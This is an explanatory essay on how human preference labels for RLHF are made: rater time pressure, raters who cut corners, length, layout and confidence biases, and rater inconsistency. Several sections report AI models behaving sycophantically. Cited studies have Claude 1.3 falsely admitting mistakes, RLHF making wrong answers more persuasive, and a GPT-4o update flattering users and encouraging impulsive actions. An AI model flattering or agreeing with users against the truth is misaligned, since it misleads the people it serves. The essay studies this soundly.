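AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that these conditions lead to worse AI systems. That may well be true, but their evidence is what workers told them. They did not compare labels made under short and long time limits, or check any labels for errors.

### Time pressure on Google's raters

Complaints about time limits go back to Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Bard's raters sometimes had as little as three minutes for a task, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*.

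Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers, whose pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for more specialised "super raters". One worker had 30 minutes per task when she began, but only 15 about six months later. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of around 500 words, sometimes more. If she was comparing two such answers, reading them at an ordinary 240 words a minute would take about four minutes. The remaining eleven would be enough to look up a few simple facts, but probably not to check an unfamiliar medical claim. Another rater, Rachael Sawyer, said she had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes.

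Managers could also change their priorities. They first told Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined in 2024, to put quality before quantity. Within days they were asking why a task had taken an hour, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

In December 2024, Google also stopped letting contractors skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, including prompts about health. It told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note. One super rater said he had to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and mathematics, of which he had "no knowledge". A note could warn the developer about such a rating, but the warning is lost if the dataset records only which response won and which lost.

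Google told the Guardian that the workers' ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". GlobalLogic declined to comment. If Google is right, rushed ratings could mislead it about the chatbot's quality without training the chatbot. The workers' accounts are good evidence of time pressure at one large contractor, but they can't show whether their ratings are used to train a reward model.

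### How far conditions vary

Pay for data work varies enormously. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP news story, quotes a Venezuelan worker in Colombia who earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. It also lists Outlier jobs for specialists at $30 to $50 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and more for highly qualified professionals, who still have little job security. A professional at the top of this range has less reason to skim than someone paid cents per task, though a short deadline or an unclear standard can affect the judgements of both.

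Accounts of the worst conditions often concern other kinds of labelling. The best-known is Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME. Outsourced workers helped to make ChatGPT less toxic by labelling descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse for a safety system. They did not compare chatbot answers, so the investigation isn't evidence about preference labels.

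Scale AI, which owns Outlier, told AFP that it publishes clear pay bands and pays at least the local minimum wage. It also said it warns workers about sensitive content, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental-health resources. It would not comment on lawsuits in which workers accuse it of failing to pay them.

### Chatbot-written and deliberately bad labels

A rater can save even more time by asking a chatbot to do the task. The label then records the chatbot's choice, but the dataset still lists it as human. Cox spoke to one contractor who did this while helping to train OpenAI's models and lost the job. The contractor "needed a little boost" and found no joy in the work.

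Reviewers on OpenAI projects look for signs that a contractor used a language model, such as repetitive wording and very fast completion. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable, and tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions, so that contractors don't learn what to hide. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. These measures probably deter some people, but the number of dismissals leaves out anyone who wasn't caught. Reviewers also have much less evidence when a contractor only chooses between two answers than when the contractor writes a critique.

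Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating the same material. A simple calculation supports that view if such raters are rare. Suppose that honest raters choose answer A 75% of the time and that 1 rater in 100 always picks the answer they think is worse. A's share falls to 74.5%, and the gap in scores falls from 1.10 to 1.07. If 1 rater in 10 did this, A would still be ahead, with a share of 70% and a gap of 0.85. However, many comparisons have only one label, and a single rater who deliberately picks the worse answer can reverse the result of those.

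*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on monitoring and paying raters, cites several studies in which noisy or reversed labels made the trained model considerably worse. It also cites methods that filter out suspicious labels or give them less weight. These methods should work best against isolated bad raters, who stand out. They are less useful when most raters on a project take the same shortcut, because then the careful raters look unusual.

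Most raters in an experiment by Hosking and colleagues passed the attention checks, which makes widespread random clicking unlikely, at least in a study of that kind. But a rater who reads both answers and passes every check may still not have time to find out which one is true. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to evaluators who lack that time.

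## How length, layout, confidence and flattery win comparisons

A rater who has no time to check whether an answer is right can still see how long it is, whether it has headings and bullet points, how sure it sounds and whether it agrees with the user. Researchers have measured how much each of these features helps an answer win, and how strongly chatbots show it after training. The two can differ because training can turn a slight leaning among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot.

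Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics. If RLHF ran to its ideal end with a correction of strength β, it would multiply the odds of answer A over answer B by

exp((rA − rB) / β)

Suppose that just under 56% of raters prefer the longer of two answers, which corresponds to a gap of 0.23 points, and that a chatbot writes the longer answer half the time before training. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the longer answer by ten, so the chatbot would write it 91% of the time. With β at 1, it would write it just under 56% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. A chatbot that started at 1% would reach only 9% with β at 0.1. Real training doesn't fully reach the optimum that the formula describes, and reward models make errors of their own, so the formula shows how training can exaggerate raters' preferences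 but doesn't predict by how much in a particular chatbot.

### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined the labels in three datasets and the effects of training on them. In WebGPT, human raters made 19,600 comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack pairs answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange and counts the one with more upvotes as the winner. In RLCD, a language model wrote the winners and losers under different prompts, such as one asking for unhelpful output, so the labels involve no human judgement.

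The WebGPT raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. But the reward model trained on these labels followed length much more closely. Across sets of eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length, where 1 would be a perfect match. RLHF then increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

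To see how much of the improvement in score came from length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The 2% estimate is unreliable because few WebGPT answers from after training were similar in length to those from before. When the researchers used a stronger correction, which kept the answers shorter, the WebGPT share rose to 15%.

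They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

Reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer earns 1 point at 156 tokens and half a point at 78 or 234 tokens, whatever it contains. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won against the model before RLHF, so 50% means no improvement.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
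|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the usual reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| RLHF with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| No RLHF, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward for length alone therefore reproduced nearly all of the improvement. The judges in these comparisons were language models used in place of people, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may themselves favour length. But the bottom row suggests that the judges did not decide by length alone. On WebGPT, the longest of eight ordinary answers averaged 141 tokens and did slightly worse than the starting model, while the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and did better. The researchers suspect that the correction kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target. Without the correction, the formula's win rate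 fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

So the reward for length may have taught the model to write fuller answers, which people could reasonably want. The result reflects worse on the reward models, which were trained on thousands of labels and did little better than the formula. These models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a larger one might learn more.

The researchers also removed examples until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, a reward model trained on the remaining examples predicted raters' choices with only 52.6% accuracy, down from 61.5%. On Stack, accuracy was still 61.9%, and the chatbot trained with that reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model. The AI judges preferred these shorter answers to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. Reward models can evidently learn something besides length, at least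 from some data.

### Adjusting leaderboards for length and style

Length also affects the leaderboards that developers use to compare models. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a model could raise its score by writing more. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition. It scored 64.3% when the researchers told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible while including everything necessary.

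They fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the identity of the model, the difficulty of the request and the difference in length. They then recalculated each win rate with the difference in length set to zero, to estimate the result for equally long answers. After this adjustment, the baseline model's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. A GPT-4 version from June 2023, which wrote fairly short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest, perhaps because their developers had tuned them to do well on AlpacaEval.

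The adjusted ranking was also closer to Arena's, which comes from human votes. The correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models in common, chance could explain the increase (p = 0.07). If the increase is real, it suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length even more than Arena's voters did.

Arena's visitors also favour longer and more heavily formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran the site, describes how the team adjusted the rankings from human votes to account for this. Arena already used the Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into a score for each AI model. The team added terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, they divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by the sum of those lengths. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for little between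 answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02), but for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33).

Length had by far the largest effect, with a weight of 0.249. If one unit is one standard deviation, the usual convention for comparing such weights, a typical advantage in length raises the chance of winning between two equally good models from 50% to 56%. That is almost the same as the leaning in WebGPT, though the two figures measure it differently. The adjustments changed some models' ranks considerably:

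| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for layout | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The last column does not necessarily show the true order of quality. LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational, since nobody assigned answers a length at random. A model that works through a problem step by step may write more and also get more answers right. Adjusting for length could then rank that model too low.

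A different set of users showed the same leanings on SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard that Scale AI launched in 2025. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* found that they strongly favoured certain styles, including longer and more formatted responses. Scale AI adjusts its rankings for length, formatting and how long a response takes to load.

### Tastes and shortcuts

Researchers often call these leanings biases, which implies that raters are making a mistake, but preferring a longer answer may not be a mistake. Longer answers often contain more, as the longer beach-date summary did, and a rater who picks one for an extra example or a useful warning is choosing it for its content.

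Raters sometimes prefer an answer's style because they take it as a sign of better content. Suppose a user asks whether dried kidney beans can go straight into a slow cooker. Answer A says yes and gives four confident steps. Answer B correctly says that the beans probably need ten minutes of hard boiling first, because they contain a toxin that a slow cooker may not get hot enough to destroy. A rater who picks A because it sounds knowledgeable wants safe advice and is using confidence as a shortcut for judging it. That rater would switch to B after learning about the toxin.

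Suppose that two answers both say to boil the beans, one in four firm steps and the other in a cautious paragraph. A rater who knows that both are correct and still picks the steps prefers that style, and training a chatbot on this preference gives people something they like. But if raters pick the steps because they take a firm tone as a sign of correctness, training on their choices teaches the chatbot to sound knowledgeable whether or not it is. The more it does so, the less users can infer from its confidence.

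Both raters leave the same kind of label. To tell a taste from a shortcut, a study would have to control several things:

- **Content.** Both answers should make the same claims, so that only the presentation differs. This is awkward for length, because an answer that is twice as long and makes the same claims is padded. Such a test measures how people feel about padding, but not whether they want more detail.
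- **Accuracy.** The researchers need to know which claims are true, and should either keep the number of errors equal or place the errors deliberately.
- **What the rater knows.** Some raters should see a reliable fact-check before choosing, and others should not.
- **Everything else about the task.** Both groups need the same requests, instructions and time, and chance should decide who goes into which group.

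If 65 of 100 raters choose the firm version of the bean advice without a fact-check, and 64 of another 100 choose it after reading that both versions are correct, raters seem to like firmness itself. If only 50 of the second group choose it, the first group seems to have taken firmness as a sign of correctness. The leaderboard adjustments can't separate these two explanations, because visitors ask their own questions and nobody checks the answers. The adjustments also average over people who like detail and people who like brevity.

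### Layout, emoji and tone

Layout adds little once the Arena formula includes length. The weights are 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. By the same calculation as for length, a typical advantage in lists would raise the chance of winning from 50% to just under 51%. When the team left length out of the formula, the weight for lists more than tripled to 0.111, probably because answers with many lists also tend to be long. Some of the apparent preference for lists may therefore be a preference for length, or for the extra content that comes with it.

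But layout can matter a good deal for individual models. Adjusting for layout alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, compared with two for length alone.

In 2025, Arena extended the method to the number of emoji and the tone of the answer. An AI model graded the tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Positive tone still had a strong effect when the team left formatting out of the formula.

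Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that many of these were replies to visitors who had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun, in which case a vote for the harsher reply favored the one that better followed the request. Requests may also partly explain the popularity of cheerful answers, since a neutral tone suits a tax question better than a birthday poem. As with the length adjustment, cheerful answers could also simply be better.

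Layout would be the easiest feature to test in a randomised trial, because software can remove bold text and bullet points without changing a word. In 2024, LMSYS said it was looking forward to running such trials on length and layout. A trial would show how much layout affects votes, but a developer would still have to decide whether the reward should include that effect. A numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow, which is a good reason to vote for it.

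### Confidence

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) comes closer to separating style from accuracy. Its first experiment used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to "how to" questions, written by four language models and by people. One group of online raters scored the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

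A different group checked the same texts for ten types of error:

- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- claims to be a person or to do things a chatbot can't
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual errors
- misrepresentation of information in the request
- self-contradiction

The researchers also included distractors, which were answers the same model had given to a different request. Raters scored these below the other answer over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention.

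The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Four types had no measurable effect, though they were also the rarest, each appearing in fewer than 1% of the texts.

Raters may have penalized factual errors only slightly because they did not mind them much, or because they did not notice them. The distractors gave an early hint that raters found it hard to judge accuracy separately from overall quality. The raters who checked for errors reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the distractors, although putting an answer under the wrong question does not make it less true. They probably had a low opinion of the whole answer and let it affect how they judged the details.

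In the second experiment, the researchers varied the style themselves. They generated 1,500 answers, some with no special instruction and others with a hidden one. One instruction told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Separate groups of raters scored quality, checked for errors, and rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers also checked a subset of 300 answers for each type of error, to estimate how many there really were. Leaving out refusals, the share of answers with factual errors was as follows:

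| Hidden instruction | According to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters got the order backwards, reporting the fewest factual errors in the authoritative answers, which had the most. The cautious answers had the fewest, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Misrepresentations of the request followed the same pattern. Raters reported them in 2.6% of authoritative answers, while the researchers reported them in 19.3%.

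The researchers' own figures are rough. If they divided the subset evenly among the five versions, they checked about 60 answers of each kind, so each percentage in the table is based on roughly 6 to 14 errors. They also concede that their checks were not strictly unbiased. But only a large mistake would reverse the pattern.

This is good evidence that raters took a shortcut, because their job was to find errors, not to say which style they liked. The instructions told them to use Google or Wikipedia, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, at a median rate of just over £13 an hour. That works out at less than three minutes per pair, so many probably had to rely on how the answer sounded. Complex language did not have the same effect. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the complex answers (18.6%) than in the simple ones (25.0%), but the raters saw little difference.

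Assertiveness also correlated with quality scores, at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. This correlation is strong, but it does not show that assertiveness caused the higher scores. Raters may have called an answer assertive because they already thought it was good, much as they wrongly reported errors in the distractors. A third factor could also raise both, since a model that has learned a subject well will tend to write about it more firmly and more usefully.

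The hidden instructions give better evidence that assertiveness affects ratings, because the researchers chose which answers would be assertive. Authoritative answers got slightly higher quality scores than ordinary ones, and cautious answers got the lowest. But besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters dislike refusals more than any other fault. A cleaner test would rewrite the same answer in a firmer or more tentative tone without changing its claims.

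There is only weak evidence that training exaggerates confidence. Among answers with similar quality scores, those from Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, were more assertive than those from the other models. Cohere's Command, which was tuned on preference scores in a different way, was less assertive for the same quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many other respects. Command's scores suggest that an answer can please raters without sounding very confident. Guidelines can also make answers less confident, as they may have done with InstructGPT's hedging about the cannonball.

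### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. For example, when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

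To find out whether human labels could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of winning when the others stayed the same. Predictions based on these estimates matched raters' choices 71.3% of the time, almost as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72%).

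None of the 23 features changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. This doesn't yet show that raters reward sycophancy, because users are often right. An answer that agrees with a correct statement is also accurate, and the features may not fully separate agreement from accuracy.

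A second test used 266 common misconceptions, so the user was always wrong. Each pair of answers contained one that convincingly agreed with the user and one that corrected the mistake and explained it. Five online raters judged each pair without internet access. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 also scored the explained corrections higher overall, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time.

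The researchers made the test deliberately severe by generating 4,096 sycophantic answers to each misconception and using another reward model to pick the most appealing. The raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, so they had no personal reason to enjoy seeing them confirmed. When they chose the wrong answer, they had most likely found it convincing, which is closer to the shortcut in the kidney-bean example than to a liking for flattery.

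### Newer evidence on agreement

Agreeing with a user is often appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, accounts for this by using an AI grader to assess whether the user's claim was valid and to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test items. The researchers applied it to Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, Arena votes and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

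Winning answers were somewhat more agreeable than losing ones, but in all three datasets the two were most often tied on agreeableness. In Anthropic's data, the winner was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

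Agreeing with users often helped an answer most when their claims were valid. For valid factual claims, more agreeable answers had an advantage of about 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Arena. Results for invalid claims varied much more. When those claims were about moral or personal matters, more agreeable answers had a 23.4-point advantage on Arena and a 3.4-point advantage in Anthropic's data, but a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment.

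Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple account in which raters like agreement and so teach models to flatter. Cheng and colleagues, whose 2026 study they cite, likewise found only slightly more sycophancy in winning answers across four datasets. That conclusion seems right about the raters but is less reassuring about training, because a 59% share is larger than the leaning towards length in WebGPT. The Meta researchers themselves point out that a reward model could learn from many cases of justified agreement that agreement is good in general, and then reward agreement with users who are wrong.

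Shapira and colleagues offer a conjecture that may explain the high Arena figure. Raters who share a user's mistake will tend to prefer answers that agree with it, and the user is the person most likely to share it. Raters should therefore favour agreement most when they judge answers to their own prompts, as Arena visitors do. The Meta figures partly fit this conjecture, but the three datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and answers.

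### Whether training makes sycophancy worse

The direct evidence that training on human comparisons makes models more sycophantic is mixed. Sharma and colleagues measured several kinds of sycophancy while Anthropic trained Claude 2. As training went on, the model adjusted its feedback more to what users said they liked, and more often repeated their mistakes about who had written a poem. But when they sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one with the highest score, it repeated such mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before RLHF began, so human comparisons can't have been the only source.

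Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. So a reward model that favours corrections on most questions can still make a chatbot more sycophantic on the rest.

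The researchers also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the resulting chatbot as little as possible. This is difficult in practice because the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, including when an answer agrees by leaving something out.

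Inappropriate agreement can also come from sources other than human labels. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges, rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played them down. Across 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question added about 7 percentage points without further training.

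### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case of a model flattering users is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

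OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, brought in fresher data, and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a separate test of each change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

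The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgement. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product. The users seemed to like the update, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. No test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

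Those users may really have enjoyed the new version. If someone likes a warm reply to a birthday poem, they like warmth, and ChatGPT would be right to provide it. But a user who gives a thumbs up when ChatGPT calls their business plan brilliant may have mistaken the praise for an honest assessment, and might want to withdraw the rating after losing money on the plan. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

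## Whether the same person gives the same answer twice

A rater who chose the RLHF summary of the beach-date post on Monday might choose the other summary if shown the same pair on Thursday. The dataset would rarely show this, because most raters never see the same pair twice. Researchers who study surveys and decisions have known about such reversals for about sixty years and have two main explanations. Some people have no view on the question and answer anyway. Others form a view while they answer, based on whatever they happen to be thinking about.

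### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

An answer from someone who has no view on the question is called a non-attitude. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse published the classic evidence for non-attitudes, comparing the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, their earlier and later answers were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to RLHF, explain that people often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically.

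People who guess can give the same answer twice by luck, so the share of people who repeat their answer can overstate how many have a firm view. If 36 out of 100 people have a firm view on a yes-or-no question and the other 64 guess, the 36 will give the same answer next time and so will about 32 of the guessers, for a total of about 68%.

Constructed preferences are different, because the person does care about something. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of gambles. One gamble might offer a 90% chance of $10 and the other a 20% chance of $45, each worth $9 on average. Many people chose the likely win when picking between the two, but put a higher price on the big win when valuing each separately. A person who looked up a stored preference would favour the same gamble both times. In 1995, Slovic argued that people often form a preference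 during the task, and that the task affects which preference they form.

A non-attitude gives a developer no information about what people want. A constructed preference shows which considerations mattered to the rater when answering that question, but the same considerations may not matter for another question. Ghafouri and colleagues expect a genuine preference to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, predict what the person does, and fit their related attitudes.

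### Repeated and similar items in two datasets

Few preference datasets allow even the first two of these tests. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that do, at least partly. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests were, also out of 100. The researchers used software that measures how close two texts are in meaning to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores. By that standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

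But many of these pairs were only similar. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other cases, the rater may have given different scores because one answer was better.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 pairs of scores come from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those the researchers considered one request more harmful than the other. For example, asking what personal details a named school keeps on its pupils is more intrusive than asking how it records their grades. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, which the researchers counted as consistent in a closer analysis.

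The other three pairs ask for the same thing in different words, so they make a fairer test. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

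| Request, in two wordings | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Raters' answers to the harmless question changed little. On the app question, many raters changed their ratings a lot, but in both directions, so the averages barely changed. On the reactor question, the first wording raised the average by 15 points. Collecting more ratings would average out the changes on the app question but would not remove the effect of wording on the reactor question. With only three pairs, it is hard to say which pattern is more common.

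### Why the typical rater looks worse than the total

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%, but they could both be true if raters with few pairs were inconsistent more often. Suppose two raters have two pairs each, a third has 20, and each rater is inconsistent on one pair. The median rater's rate is then 50%, but the overall rate is 3 in 24, or 12.5%.

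The two figures more likely describe different sets of pairs. In a robustness check, applying the same similarity threshold to PRISM gave 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, a share close to the median.

The average difference in scores, which the paper gives as 23.7 points across the 683 pairs, also suggests a mix-up. If four-fifths of those pairs were less than 15 points apart, the rest would have to average about 63 points apart to produce that figure, but the inconsistent pairs the researchers examined most closely were only 35 points apart.

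The software matched prompts, so the larger set probably contains many different answers to the same prompt, which a careful rater should often score differently. The 56.4% is therefore poor evidence that the typical rater contradicts themselves more than half the time.

### Sorting the inconsistent ratings

To find out what lay behind the inconsistencies, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. The scores in these pairs were between 15 and 90 points apart. The researchers sorted them into four groups:

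| Classification | Pairs | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A routine greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | 22.0 | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

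The researchers could not think of any preference that would lead someone to give all three scores to the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello". The same person can reasonably find the reply about Kanye West balanced on one day and evasive on another. The rater who gave 47 to an answer that only repeated the prompt probably had not read the answer properly.

These cases show that people sometimes score identical text very differently, but not how often they do. The researchers picked only inconsistent cases, so a rater who gave the same greeting 80 and then 82 would not appear. The 57% in the first group is a share of the inconsistent pairs, so it doesn't measure what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

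Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted the pairs themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about that kind of content. They classified all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. This result follows largely from how they sorted the pairs, though they take it as a sign that the categories are meaningful. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

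Carelessness could also explain some of the inconsistency. The researchers reply that even raters who pass attention checks give inconsistent answers, and that the inconsistencies vary with the wording and the type of content.

Both datasets contain scores, but most reward models learn from comparisons. Suppose a rater gives a warm greeting 60 and a curt one 40, and a week later gives them 95 and 75. Both scores rose by 35 points, but the rater still prefers the warm greeting. Inconsistent scores may therefore exaggerate how often a rater would reverse a comparison.

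### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at whether inconsistent raters affect the verdict on what is harmful. Three AI models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme, the researchers calculated

Inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random groups of the same rater's scores

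An inconsistency value of 1 means that a rater's scores for one type of request, such as privacy requests, vary as much as a small random sample of that rater's scores. Most raters averaged less than 1. The more consistent half of raters rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

The researchers also simulated panels of five raters, counting a request as harmful if at least three raters scored it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, they report 17 reversals for panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters and 11 for panels drawn only from the less consistent half, without explaining how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

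The measure is questionable because raters never answer the same question twice. A theme can include both trivial and serious requests. A rater who scores a trivial privacy question 5 and a serious one 80 has noticed a real difference, but this raises the variance within the theme and so lowers the rater's consistency score. Someone who gives every privacy request 90 gets a perfect score. The "consistent" raters could therefore have found more harm because they rated everything in a theme severely.

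The simulation is good evidence that the choice of raters can change safety labels, but weak evidence that the removed raters had no real views. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting raters this way would improve a reward model.

### Choices swapped behind the rater's back

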